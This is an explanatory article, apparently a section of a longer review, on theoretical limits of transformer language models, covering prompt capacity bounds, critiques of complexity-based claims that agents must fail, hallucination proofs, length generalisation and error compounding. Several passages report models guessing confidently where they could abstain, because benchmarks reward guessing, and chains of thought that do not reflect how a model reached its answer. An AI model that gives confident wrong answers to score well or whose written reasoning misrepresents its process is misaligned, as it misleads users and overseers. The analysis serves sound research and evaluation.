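Beyond this length, the accessible share shrinks exponentially. With the constants Meyer and colleagues give for Llama-3.2-1B, the limit is about 1,970 output tokens per prompt vector.

To test the formula, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of several small models and searched for one to five vectors that would make each model reproduce a given text. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. This length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. For passages from books, Llama-3.2-1B reached about a fourteenth of the theoretical limit. They describe the bound as accurate to within a factor of 10, but even its most refined version is off by more than that for two of the seven models they compared.

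The counting is simpler for prompts made of ordinary tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that short prompts can't elicit every long answer, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows at most $(V+1)^m$ prompts of up to $m$ tokens. The same limit applies to any deterministic program, which can't have more distinct outputs than inputs, and it is why no compression program can shrink every file. It restricts how much arbitrary text a short prompt can specify, but doesn't stop a model from working out the answer to a problem.

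Meyer and colleagues go further and claim that most sequences are inaccessible however long the prompt is, which they say explains why transformers fail to copy long strings. The first bound can't explain this failure, because a prompt for copying already contains the whole string. They need a second theorem, which rests on an assumption they acknowledge is not trivial, that a model can't distinguish prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution.

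In their copying experiment, models trained on random strings of up to 50 tokens copied short strings almost perfectly, then failed abruptly beyond a length that varied by model. But if $\varepsilon$ is the same as in the first bound, the second theorem guarantees inaccessible sequences for Llama-3.2-1B only beyond about $10^{10{,}700}$ tokens. All the observed failures occurred within the models' context windows, so training on short strings is a much more likely cause.

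## Do complexity theorems show that AI agents must fail?

The most widely reported argument that AI agents must fail is much simpler than the proofs covered so far. In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin Sikka argue that a language model can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. They say the same of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little or no supervision. Few people noticed the paper until Wired featured it in January 2026. Futurism then reported that the paper claimed the limit was "pretty low".

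The argument has four steps:

1. To process a prompt of $N$ tokens, a model whose vectors have length $d$ performs about $N^2 d$ operations, whatever the prompt asks for.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
3. By the time-hierarchy theorem, a classic result about computers, the model can't carry out those tasks correctly. It will therefore hallucinate, which usually means stating something false with confidence. Sikka and Sikka also count right answers that the model reaches by accident.
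4. A second model that checks the first has the same limit, so it can't reliably catch the mistakes.

### Counting the operations

The first step is roughly right for a single pass. The amount of work depends only on the length of the prompt, so a harder question of the same length doesn't get more. Sikka and Sikka found that Llama-3.2-3B performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. Their formula, with $d = 3{,}072$, gives fewer than 900,000 because it covers only attention. At this length, nearly all the work is multiplying vectors by the model's 3.2 billion weights.

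An answer usually takes many passes, however. If the model reads $N$ tokens and writes $T$, attention takes about

$$(N+T)^2\, d$$

operations in total, and the length of the prompt doesn't fix $T$. A commenter in a forum thread on *Hallucination Stations* compared the mistake to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

The number of operations is also the wrong measure of a single pass's limits. Tracking the five cups takes far fewer than $N^2 d$ operations, but the obstacle is the number of stages that must run in order.

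Sikka and Sikka's own examples don't fit their argument well. One is multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, which takes $n^3$ multiplications by the textbook method. But the prompt has to contain both matrices. They have $2n^2$ entries, so $N$ is at least $2n^2$, and

$$N^2 d \;\ge\; (2n^2)^2\, d \;=\; 4n^4 d \;>\; n^3$$

For $n = 100$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the task takes a million multiplications, while the formula gives 1.2 trillion operations for one pass over the prompt. The model then needs at least 10,000 more passes to write out the product. It might still get the product wrong, but a shortage of operations wouldn't be the reason. The same calculation applies to another of the paper's examples, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, if the prompt gives the distances as a full table.

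The paper claims that the model fails once the sides of the matrices exceed its vocabulary size, though the operation count doesn't depend on vocabulary size. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Two matrices with sides that long have about 33 billion entries in total, so they wouldn't fit in any current context window.

A better example has a short prompt and a huge output. Suppose we ask for every string of $k$ letters that uses only a and b. The request is a few dozen tokens long, but there are $2^k$ strings. Each string takes at least one token to write, so the model makes at least $2^k$ passes, and its work grows with the task. For $k = 20$, the list has 1,048,576 strings and overflows a million-token window. For $k = 100$, it has about $10^{30}$ strings, which no computer could print.

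Sikka and Sikka add that a model can't correctly give the number of such strings. This is a mistake, because counting the strings doesn't require listing them. There are 1,024 strings of ten letters, and a model can calculate this number by doubling 1 ten times.

### The time-hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In the theorem's usual form, if $t_1(n)$ and $t_2(n)$ are reasonable time limits and $t_2$ grows faster than $t_1 \log t_1$, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about $t_2(n)$ steps but not in about $t_1(n)$. For example, a computer can solve some problems in $n^3$ steps that it can't solve in $n^2$.

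The proof constructs such a problem using a program D, which receives the text of another program, runs that program on that same text for $t_1$ steps, and then gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within $t_1$ steps can match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text. D itself takes slightly longer than $t_1$, since it has to simulate the other program and count the steps.

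The theorem therefore proves that hard problems exist, but it doesn't identify any everyday task as one of them. Showing that a particular task needs $n^3$ steps takes a separate proof. Matrix multiplication doesn't need that many, since Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. An opinion piece in Financial Express defending the Sikkas gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reviews contracts successfully for months and then meets one that exceeds its capacity. Such a contract may exist, but the theorem gives no reason to think it does.

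Nothing in the proof is specific to transformers either. A laptop program that always stops after $n^2$ steps fails on the same problems, but we can let it run for longer, just as we can let a language model write more tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved the corresponding theorem for transformers:

$$\mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)\big) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big)$$

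Here $r(n)$ is any reasonable budget of at least $n$ tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is any positive number. Even raising the budget from about $n$ tokens to about $n^{1.01}$ makes new problems solvable.

The proof uses the fact that transformers with chain of thought and Turing machines can imitate each other. The imitation is inefficient, so combining it with the 1965 theorem shows only that a budget of $n^9$ achieves more than a budget of $n$. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding inputs with filler symbols. If raising the budget from $n$ to $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ gained nothing, then by the filler argument, raising it to $n^{1+2\varepsilon}$ would gain nothing either. Repeating this step would eventually imply that $n^9$ achieves no more than $n$, which contradicts the first result. The theorem assumes the same idealised transformers as Merrill and Sabharwal's work.

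For any token budget, there are problems that a transformer can't solve within it, but a larger budget is enough for some of them. Sikka and Sikka use only the first of these facts.

### Solving and checking

In the fourth step, a second agent has to verify the first one's work. Sikka and Sikka claim that this is often harder than the work itself. Their example is a salesperson who must visit $n$ cities by the shortest route. Checking the length of a proposed route takes only $n$ additions, but checking that no shorter route exists is much harder. They count $(n-1)!/2$ routes to compare, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for 20 cities.

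Even this doesn't require comparing every route. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the best routes through small sets of cities and extends them to larger sets. It takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps, or roughly 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially, and no known method is guaranteed to solve every case with a few hundred cities in a reasonable time.

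When a question has one right answer, checking an answer can't be much harder than finding it, because the checker can solve the problem again and compare. (In the travelling salesperson problem, it can compare the lengths of the two routes.) Checking is often far easier. Filling in a hard Sudoku may take a long search, while checking a completed grid means reading each row, column and box once.

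Matrix multiplication is a counterexample to the fourth step. According to Sikka and Sikka, checking a task that needs $n^3$ operations would generally need at least $n^3$ operations too. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether $AB = C$ without multiplying $A$ by $B$. The checker picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After 20 tries, a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. For $n = 1{,}000$, the 20 tries take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the textbook method.

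Some checks still require an impractical amount of computation, such as confirming that a delivery schedule for hundreds of lorries is the best possible. This limits human auditors and ordinary software as much as language models. Financial Express compares a model that checks its own work to a ruler that calibrates itself. Two copies of a model may well make the same mistakes, but the cause would be their shared training rather than the number of operations.

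### Reasoning models and added components

Sikka and Sikka anticipate the reply that reasoning models do more computation by writing more tokens. They say that "intuitively" they don't believe this is enough, and promise a more rigorous analysis later. Their first reason is that reasoning doesn't raise the limit on computation per token, and a single step of a task may exceed that limit. Their second is that token budgets are far smaller than many tasks would require. They cite Apple's study of reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as support.

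The first reason doesn't hold in principle, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction breaks any computation into steps that are each small enough for one pass. A trained model may still take steps that are too large, but that is a weakness in what it has learned.

The second reason is sound, but it makes the argument about efficiency rather than impossibility. Writing out the million multiplications needed to multiply two 100-by-100 matrices would overflow a million-token window. An ordinary program can do the same work in a fraction of a second, so it makes more sense for the model to call one.

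Futurism quotes Vishal Sikka as telling Wired that a "pure" language model has an inherent limitation, but that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The paper also concedes that several models working together can do more than one model can. Both concessions weaken its theorem, which explicitly covers agents as well as models. Agents usually come with such components, and if several models can do more by making more passes and exchanging text, one model can do the same by writing text and reading it back.

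Futurism also reports AI companies' reply that guardrails outside the model can filter out hallucinations, and that customers will trust agents once mistakes are rare enough. The complexity argument can't confirm or refute this prediction about error rates, because the time-hierarchy theorem doesn't show how often a model will be given a problem too hard for it.

Financial Express objects that tools only move the problem, because the model has to decide when to use a calculator, and a model that can't tell when it has reached its limit may never use one. This can happen, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, since recognising a large multiplication takes much less work than doing it. No one has to judge the difficulty in advance either, because the software around the model can set a time limit, and the system can report that it has no answer if the computation hasn't finished by then.

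The theorems support only a narrower claim, that a model that must answer in one pass, or within a set number of tokens, will face some tasks on which it can only guess or decline to answer. The same is true of any computer with a fixed limit on its running time, so this is no reason to expect a different architecture to do better.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other theorems address hallucination without counting operations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function $f$ that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, however many examples it has trained on, it answers at least one question differently from $f$.

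The proof uses diagonalisation, the same trick that program D relies on. List all the models in one order and all the questions in another. Then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number says. In this small example, $f$ adds one to that model's answer:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
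| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 7 | **5** |
| Correct answer according to $f$ | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Every model is wrong about at least one question. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) allows a question to have many correct answers and counts every answer as correct except the model's most probable one.

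The weakness is in how these proofs define truth. If question 0 is "What is 2 + 2?" and model 0 answers 4, then the correct answer according to $f$ is 5. Such a function exists, but it needn't have anything to do with real-world facts. The theorem shows that for every model we can define a set of "truths" that the model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, so nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world either. That doesn't follow, because a model doesn't have to be right about every function someone could define.

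The theorem does show that no training procedure can learn every computable function from examples. It applies to learning software of any architecture, so it can't show that transformers have a lower ceiling than other systems. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't apply to models with access to databases or other tools, which supply information about $f$ beyond the training examples.

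Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million tokens would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would encounter them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model fails on the same set of acceptable answers, but still concludes that these errors can be made negligibly rare.

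Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add an argument from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. A model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could correct those answers with a table and so solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. Unlike the diagonal argument, this one concerns a question programmers actually ask, but it applies only if the model must answer yes or no.

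### Models that can decline to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that anyone could easily build a model that doesn't hallucinate. It would use a database to answer a fixed set of questions and a calculator to do arithmetic, and it would reply "I don't know" to everything else. A system for the halting problem can similarly run a program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. This system is never wrong, though it leaves many questions unanswered.

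Xu and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but argue that once it answers any question outside its training data, we can construct a formal world in which that answer is false. The same is true even of the calculator, whose answer of 11 for 3 + 8 would be wrong in a world where the sum was 12. This strange sense of "hallucinate" gives the calculator's owner no reason to distrust it.

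Kalai and colleagues agree that computational complexity limits every AI system. A model asked to decrypt a message without the key may have no feasible way to find the answer, but it can validly respond "I don't know." Complexity theorems limit how many questions a system can answer correctly. Contrary to Sikka and Sikka's theorem, they don't force it to give false answers to the rest.

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to how companies train models. The first stage of training produces a base model, which imitates the statistics of its training text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will give false answers to at least 20 per cent of birthday questions. This lower bound applies to models whose probabilities match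 how often things occur in the text, which standard training encourages. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which introduced an earlier form of the bound, warned against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

Later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model always does better by guessing. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

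$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should decline. Kalai and colleagues published a later version of the work in Nature in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

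OpenAI, which employs most of the researchers, writes in its summary of the findings, *Why language models hallucinate*, that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. It adds that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Unanswerable questions would lower the accuracy of any system, including a human expert, but Futurism presents the statement about accuracy as an admission that the technology has fundamental limits built into its architecture.

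In practice, models can fail to abstain when they should. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. On nearly nine in ten of the others, it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, which amounts to more than a third of the whole test. Declining has a drawback for an agent too, because the task stays undone until a person takes over. There is therefore a real risk that an agent will press on with a contract it can't handle, but the way its training and tests are scored explains that behaviour better than the number of operations in a pass.

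## Can models learn the steps and extend them to longer problems?

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces its errors on a few examples, so it reaches a solution only if a series of small improvements leads there. The training examples also have a maximum length, and a model that learned to track cups through 30 swaps may fail at 60. Solving problems longer than any in training is called length generalisation, and a bigger network doesn't guarantee it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained on sums of 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, however, models could add 60-digit ones.

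### Why training misses parity

Parity, the light-switch puzzle, lies inside TC0. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that can in principle solve it, but they could not get training to find the same solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the failure by the problem's sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. For an input of 10,000 bits, the sensitivity is 10,000 for parity, about 80 on average for majority, and 1 for reporting the first bit. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) calls parity, in a sense, the most sensitive function of this kind.

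Attention computes averages, so changing one bit in 10,000 barely changes the result. To reverse its answer when a single bit flips, the network has to amplify that tiny difference. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, and dividing by a very small spread scales the vector up by a very large factor. But the same scaling amplifies small errors in the weights.

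Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem. Let $s_n$ be the average sensitivity on inputs of $n$ bits, and let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the average squared change in the output when we move the weights a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. For a network with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d > 12L$ and outputs of 1 or −1,

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\ \liminf_{n \to \infty}\ S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{s_n}{n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

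The last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get longer. For parity, $s_n = n$, so the right side is close to 1. A network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers, also has an average squared error of 1. So if we disturb a network that computes parity, even slightly, it does no better than that on long enough inputs. Training would have to find the exact solution, and examples of limited length don't provide the information to do that.

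In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, networks trained on parity became steadily more fragile as the inputs got longer. Networks trained on majority or on the first bit were orders of magnitude less fragile, and input length made little difference to their fragility. During training on 25-bit parity, fragility jumped when the error fell to zero.

Written steps remove the difficulty, because each running parity depends only on the previous one and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found little fragility with written steps, even at around 300 bits. This also explains Li and colleagues' finding that written steps made modular addition easier to learn.

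The theorem covers only networks in which every position sees the whole input, while in language models each position sees only itself and earlier positions. It also describes only what happens near a solution, not the path that training takes.

Other proofs do cover training. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua showed in 2022 that recurrent networks can learn some otherwise unlearnable problems if the training data include the intermediate results. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. In their version of parity, only some of the bits count, and the network has to learn which. Gradient training on final answers alone needs a very large number of updates. A single update is enough if the examples include the intermediate parities and the network receives the correct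 earlier steps as it predicts each new one. Neither proof covers problems longer than those in training.

### C-RASP and the ideal learner

The main theory of length generalisation uses a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program stores true-or-false values and counts at every position in a text. It can compare and add counts, but it can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. A program can decide whether a text has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the totals. It can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by verifying that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 throughout the text and is 0 at the end. An extended version can also use simple facts about position, such as which token came just before.

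Attention can do this type of counting by giving equal weight to all earlier positions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* linked C-RASP to learning by analysing an idealised learner. The learner is given every input up to some length, along with the right answers. From the networks that fit all of them perfectly, it selects a simple one that treats positions according to their relative distance alone. If a C-RASP program solves the problem, the selected network also works on longer inputs once the training length passes some threshold.

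Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate the threshold in general from the size of the program, even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. Their proof uses the fact that, for any equation in whole numbers, there is a C-RASP program that accepts a text only if its letter counts solve the equation. To distinguish this program from one that rejects everything, the learner must see a text that encodes a solution. If we could calculate how long the training texts must be, we could search all texts up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do for every equation.

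For transformers with fixed precision, the length of the training examples needed has a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case the learner needs examples that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its researchers know of, and also derives an exponential bound on the number of examples.

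Predictions based on C-RASP can also be wrong. In one task that Altabaa and colleagues tested, a network must find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol, see what followed it, and repeat the process from there. C-RASP programs can't choose where to look based on content, so the task should be hard according to the theory. But small transformers learned it and succeeded at greater lengths. If a task can't be written in C-RASP, that is therefore a warning sign, but not proof, that a transformer will fail.

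### Guaranteed generalisation stays inside TC0

A chain of thought can let C-RASP programs compute more. Plain C-RASP can't compute parity, but a program that writes intermediate steps can. It alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops once it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. The program only has to compare two counts and look at the previous word.

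Oliver Kraus, Yash Sarrof and colleagues proved a limit on this approach in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. With a finite vocabulary and standard position encodings, any yes-or-no problem that a C-RASP program solves with a chain of thought, however long, is in TC0, which is also the upper bound for a single pass. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such program can track the five cups for lists of every length, although Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built transformer can.

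The proof splits the work between Alice, who has the input, and Bob, who writes the chain. Bob needs only the input's counts and last few tokens, because the program uses nothing else from the input and he can update the counts from the text he writes. With $c$ counts and an input of $n$ tokens, there are at most $(n+1)^c$ combinations of counts, which is polynomial in $n$. A TC0 circuit can compute Alice's counts, then use a table to look up the answer Bob would eventually reach.

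This version of TC0 is broader than the one defined in the first section because it lets each input length have its own table. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the result of Jiang and colleagues, whose counting method can carry out any computation on an input that repeats a single letter. Such an input contains no information except its length, so the table for that length can hold the answer.

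Kraus and colleagues conclude that for problems outside TC0, the ideal learner must fail infinitely often for some choice of how much longer the test inputs are than the training inputs. They expect the same for models with rotary position encodings, which most current open models use. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every test length, but a model trained on 50 swaps might still succeed at 100.

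### Signposts and recorded changes

The trouble comes from two operations, copying text and finding the latest value. To copy a long text, a model has to find its place, usually by matching the last few tokens it wrote, but several places match if the text repeats itself. A model that simulates a Turing machine may have written to the same cell many times, and it needs the most recent symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof solves this with a small bonus for later positions, but there is no known method of this sort that the ideal learner would extend to longer texts.

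Kraus and colleagues get around the first obstacle with signpost tokens. Each cell of the tape gets a unique label, which appears next to the cell's symbol in the input and again whenever the chain refers to that cell. The model can then find a cell by matching labels, and it only needs to learn to tell whether two labels are equal or adjacent. Longer problems need more labels, so the vocabulary is no longer finite.

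For the second obstacle, the chain records changes instead of values. When a cell goes from 0 to 1, the model writes "0→1" rather than "1". The number of times that a cell has gained a symbol $\tau$, minus the number of times it has lost it, then shows whether the symbol is there now:

$$B_\tau = I_\tau + \sum_{\sigma \neq \tau} N_{\sigma \to \tau} - \sum_{\sigma \neq \tau} N_{\tau \to \sigma}$$

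Here $I_\tau$ is 1 if the cell started with $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $N_{\sigma \to \tau}$ counts the recorded changes from $\sigma$ to $\tau$. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The balance for 1 is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and for 0 it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the cell now holds 1. The model gets the right answer without working out which change came last.

With both devices, a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, and the ideal learner extends it to longer problems. Each step of a one-tape machine takes four tokens: the machine's state, the label of the current cell, a separator and the change.

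To test the idea, Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million weights on parity, true-or-false formulas and the cups puzzle. Training problems had lengths up to 30 or 50, and test problems were up to twice as long. The numbering in each training example started at a random point so that training covered all the labels.

With a training length of 30, ordinary written steps failed to generalise on parity, but recorded changes worked reliably up to 60 bits. Signposts clearly helped with formulas. On the cups task, signposts extended success to 1.7 times the training length, or about 51 swaps, and adding recorded changes improved the results further. With a training length of 50, only one run learned to generalise on the cups task, even with both signposts and recorded changes. Kraus and colleagues suspect that these models needed more training.

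They also looked at where models first went wrong on an easier version of the cups task with only two kinds of object. Signposts greatly reduced copying mistakes. Wrong updates then became the most common error on long lists, and recording changes kept those rare too. These results match the theory. But the published accuracies come from the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer problems, so they show what training can achieve more than how often it succeeds.

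### What the theorem leaves open for large models

Unlike the ideal learner, a large language model has a fixed context window, so it needs only finitely many labels. Kraus and colleagues calculate that a window of $N$ tokens needs at most $N/2$ labels. Line numbers could serve as these labels. Numbers written in digits use a finite vocabulary, so the theorem still applies to them at unlimited lengths, but they can label every step within one window.

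A developer can also train on problems as long as the context window, so the model never has to handle longer problems than it saw in training. That may be expensive, but it is consistent with the theorem. On the other hand, gradient descent may fail where the ideal learner succeeds, and Kraus and colleagues leave open how to make it succeed reliably. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so a theory of language models would have to account for their data as well as their architecture.

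Some evidence suggests that the same devices help pretrained models. Kraus and colleagues gave three open models with 7, 24 and 70 billion weights five worked examples each, with or without numbers as signposts. Numbering generally improved accuracy on the formula and cup problems, especially longer ones. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. They did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "9 -> 0", but the comments also gave away part of the solution by marking which lines replaced an earlier value. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a reasoning model.

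### Training that does extend

The most encouraging theorem is about what transformers learn through gradient descent. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies state tracking in a one-layer transformer without position encodings. Each problem is a list of equations such as "$x_1 = g_1(x_0)$", where $g_1$ is an action that changes the state. The network learns from examples of only one or two steps. It first learns to apply an action, then to find the right equation and the latest state in the text.

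How far the chain extends depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with turning a dial, the model can solve problems whose length is a fixed power of the vocabulary size. When the model follows a single object through a series of shuffles, the chain extends only to a constant multiple of the training length. Of the 120 shuffles of five cups, for example, 24 move a given cup from position 1 to position 3. Other equations in the text can therefore give the right answer by coincidence, and the model learns to focus its attention less sharply.

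By this definition, a model that writes the whole row of cups has the advantage, because only one shuffle turns a given row into another. The paper's main experiment doesn't test this, since it compares a six-position dial with single objects in shuffles of five.

Self-training improves on the weaker result. The network solves problems somewhat longer than those it has already learned to solve, then trains on its own solutions, and each round doubles the length it can handle. It reaches the maximum length in this setting after a number of rounds proportional to $\log d$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size. Huang and colleagues describe this as the first proof that gradient training can teach a transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem through written steps.

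This result doesn't conflict with the theorem about finite vocabularies, because every equation has its own variable name and the supply of names grows with the problem. The names work like signposts. The proof also makes learning easier by providing correct steps at the start and fixing most of the attention weights at zero. It shows that gradient descent can find a chain that extends to longer problems, in a setting designed to make the right equation easy to find.

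### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Before most of this theory existed, the best-known evidence on learning came from *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. The paper tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on multiplication, a puzzle about who lives in which house, and a task that has to be solved in stages. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 per cent of the time. It did well on the smallest house puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones.

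Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved almost all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included written steps. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data and had not learned a general method.

These results are now out of date, and they were never evidence of a hard ceiling, since multiplication is in TC0. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber showed the role of training in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They trained GPT-2 Small, a much weaker model than GPT-3, on multiplication with written steps, then gradually removed the steps from the examples. It ended up multiplying nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy while writing only the answer. With ordinary training, the same model couldn't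 get past four digits. Since the architecture was the same in both cases, it could always have multiplied nine-digit numbers with the right weights, but only the gradual method found them.

Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues investigated the cause in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). A middle digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits that are far apart in the text. With ordinary training, the network did not learn these long-range connections. Adding a training target that rewarded the network for tracking the running sum fixed this.

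### Chains outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues made the broader claim that chains of thought reproduce patterns from the training data and break down outside it. They trained small transformers from scratch on simple operations on strings of letters, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, with the steps written out. The networks were perfect on combinations of operations from their training data, but on new combinations of the same operations, only 0.01 per cent of their outputs were completely correct. Networks trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

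The experiment shows that writing out steps isn't enough to make a network generalise, but it is weak evidence about large models. The networks had seen only one length, so nothing in their training showed how the procedure should change with length, whereas even the ideal learner sees every length up to its maximum. A little extra training on the new cases also fixed the failures. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has seen operations combined in far more ways, and the study can't show how much that helps.

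### Does the written text carry the computation?

A model can write plausible steps without using them. Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a log of a standard search algorithm's steps before the path, so a program could check whether the logs a model wrote were valid. Models trained on correct logs often found the right path after writing an invalid log.

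The researchers then paired each maze with the log from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched examples performed about as well as the others, and sometimes better on unfamiliar types of maze. A log from another maze contains no partial results for the current one, so the models can't have been using it as a record of their search.

This is strong evidence that we shouldn't assume a chain describes how a model reached its answer. Written steps could still be useful as computation, though. The path is itself a series of tokens that the model writes and reads back, and on mazes of limited size the network may be able to do the rest of the computation inside its layers.

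The cup problem is different once the list is too long for the model to track in a single pass. Only tokens can carry the current order of the cups from the top layer back to the bottom, so at least some of them must contain information about it. People might not recognise that information, since a model could use an arbitrary code for the 120 possible orders. Its chain would then look meaningless but still contain what the next step needs.

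## Do errors pile up until long chains fail?

A model that tracks the cups through 10,000 swaps by writing out every row has 10,000 chances to misplace a cup, and a single mistake can spoil the final order. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this problem dooms language models, because they write one token at a time and each token builds on the ones before it. A slide from one of his lectures, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, assumes that each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

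$$(1-e)^n$$

The same formula applies to steps of any size. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$, and this chance halves every $\ln 2 / (-\ln p)$ steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps until the chance halves | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Chance of 10,000 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
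| 99.9% | 693 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% | 37% |

The table can also be read as good news for language models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks trivial on a test of single steps, yet it makes the tasks a model can finish ten times as long. In general, the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ has about

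$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. When errors are rare, halving the per-step error rate (the probability of getting one step wrong) doubles this length. Steady exponential growth in the length of tasks, such as the research group METR has measured for software work, is therefore compatible with ever smaller gains on each step.

### What the formula assumes

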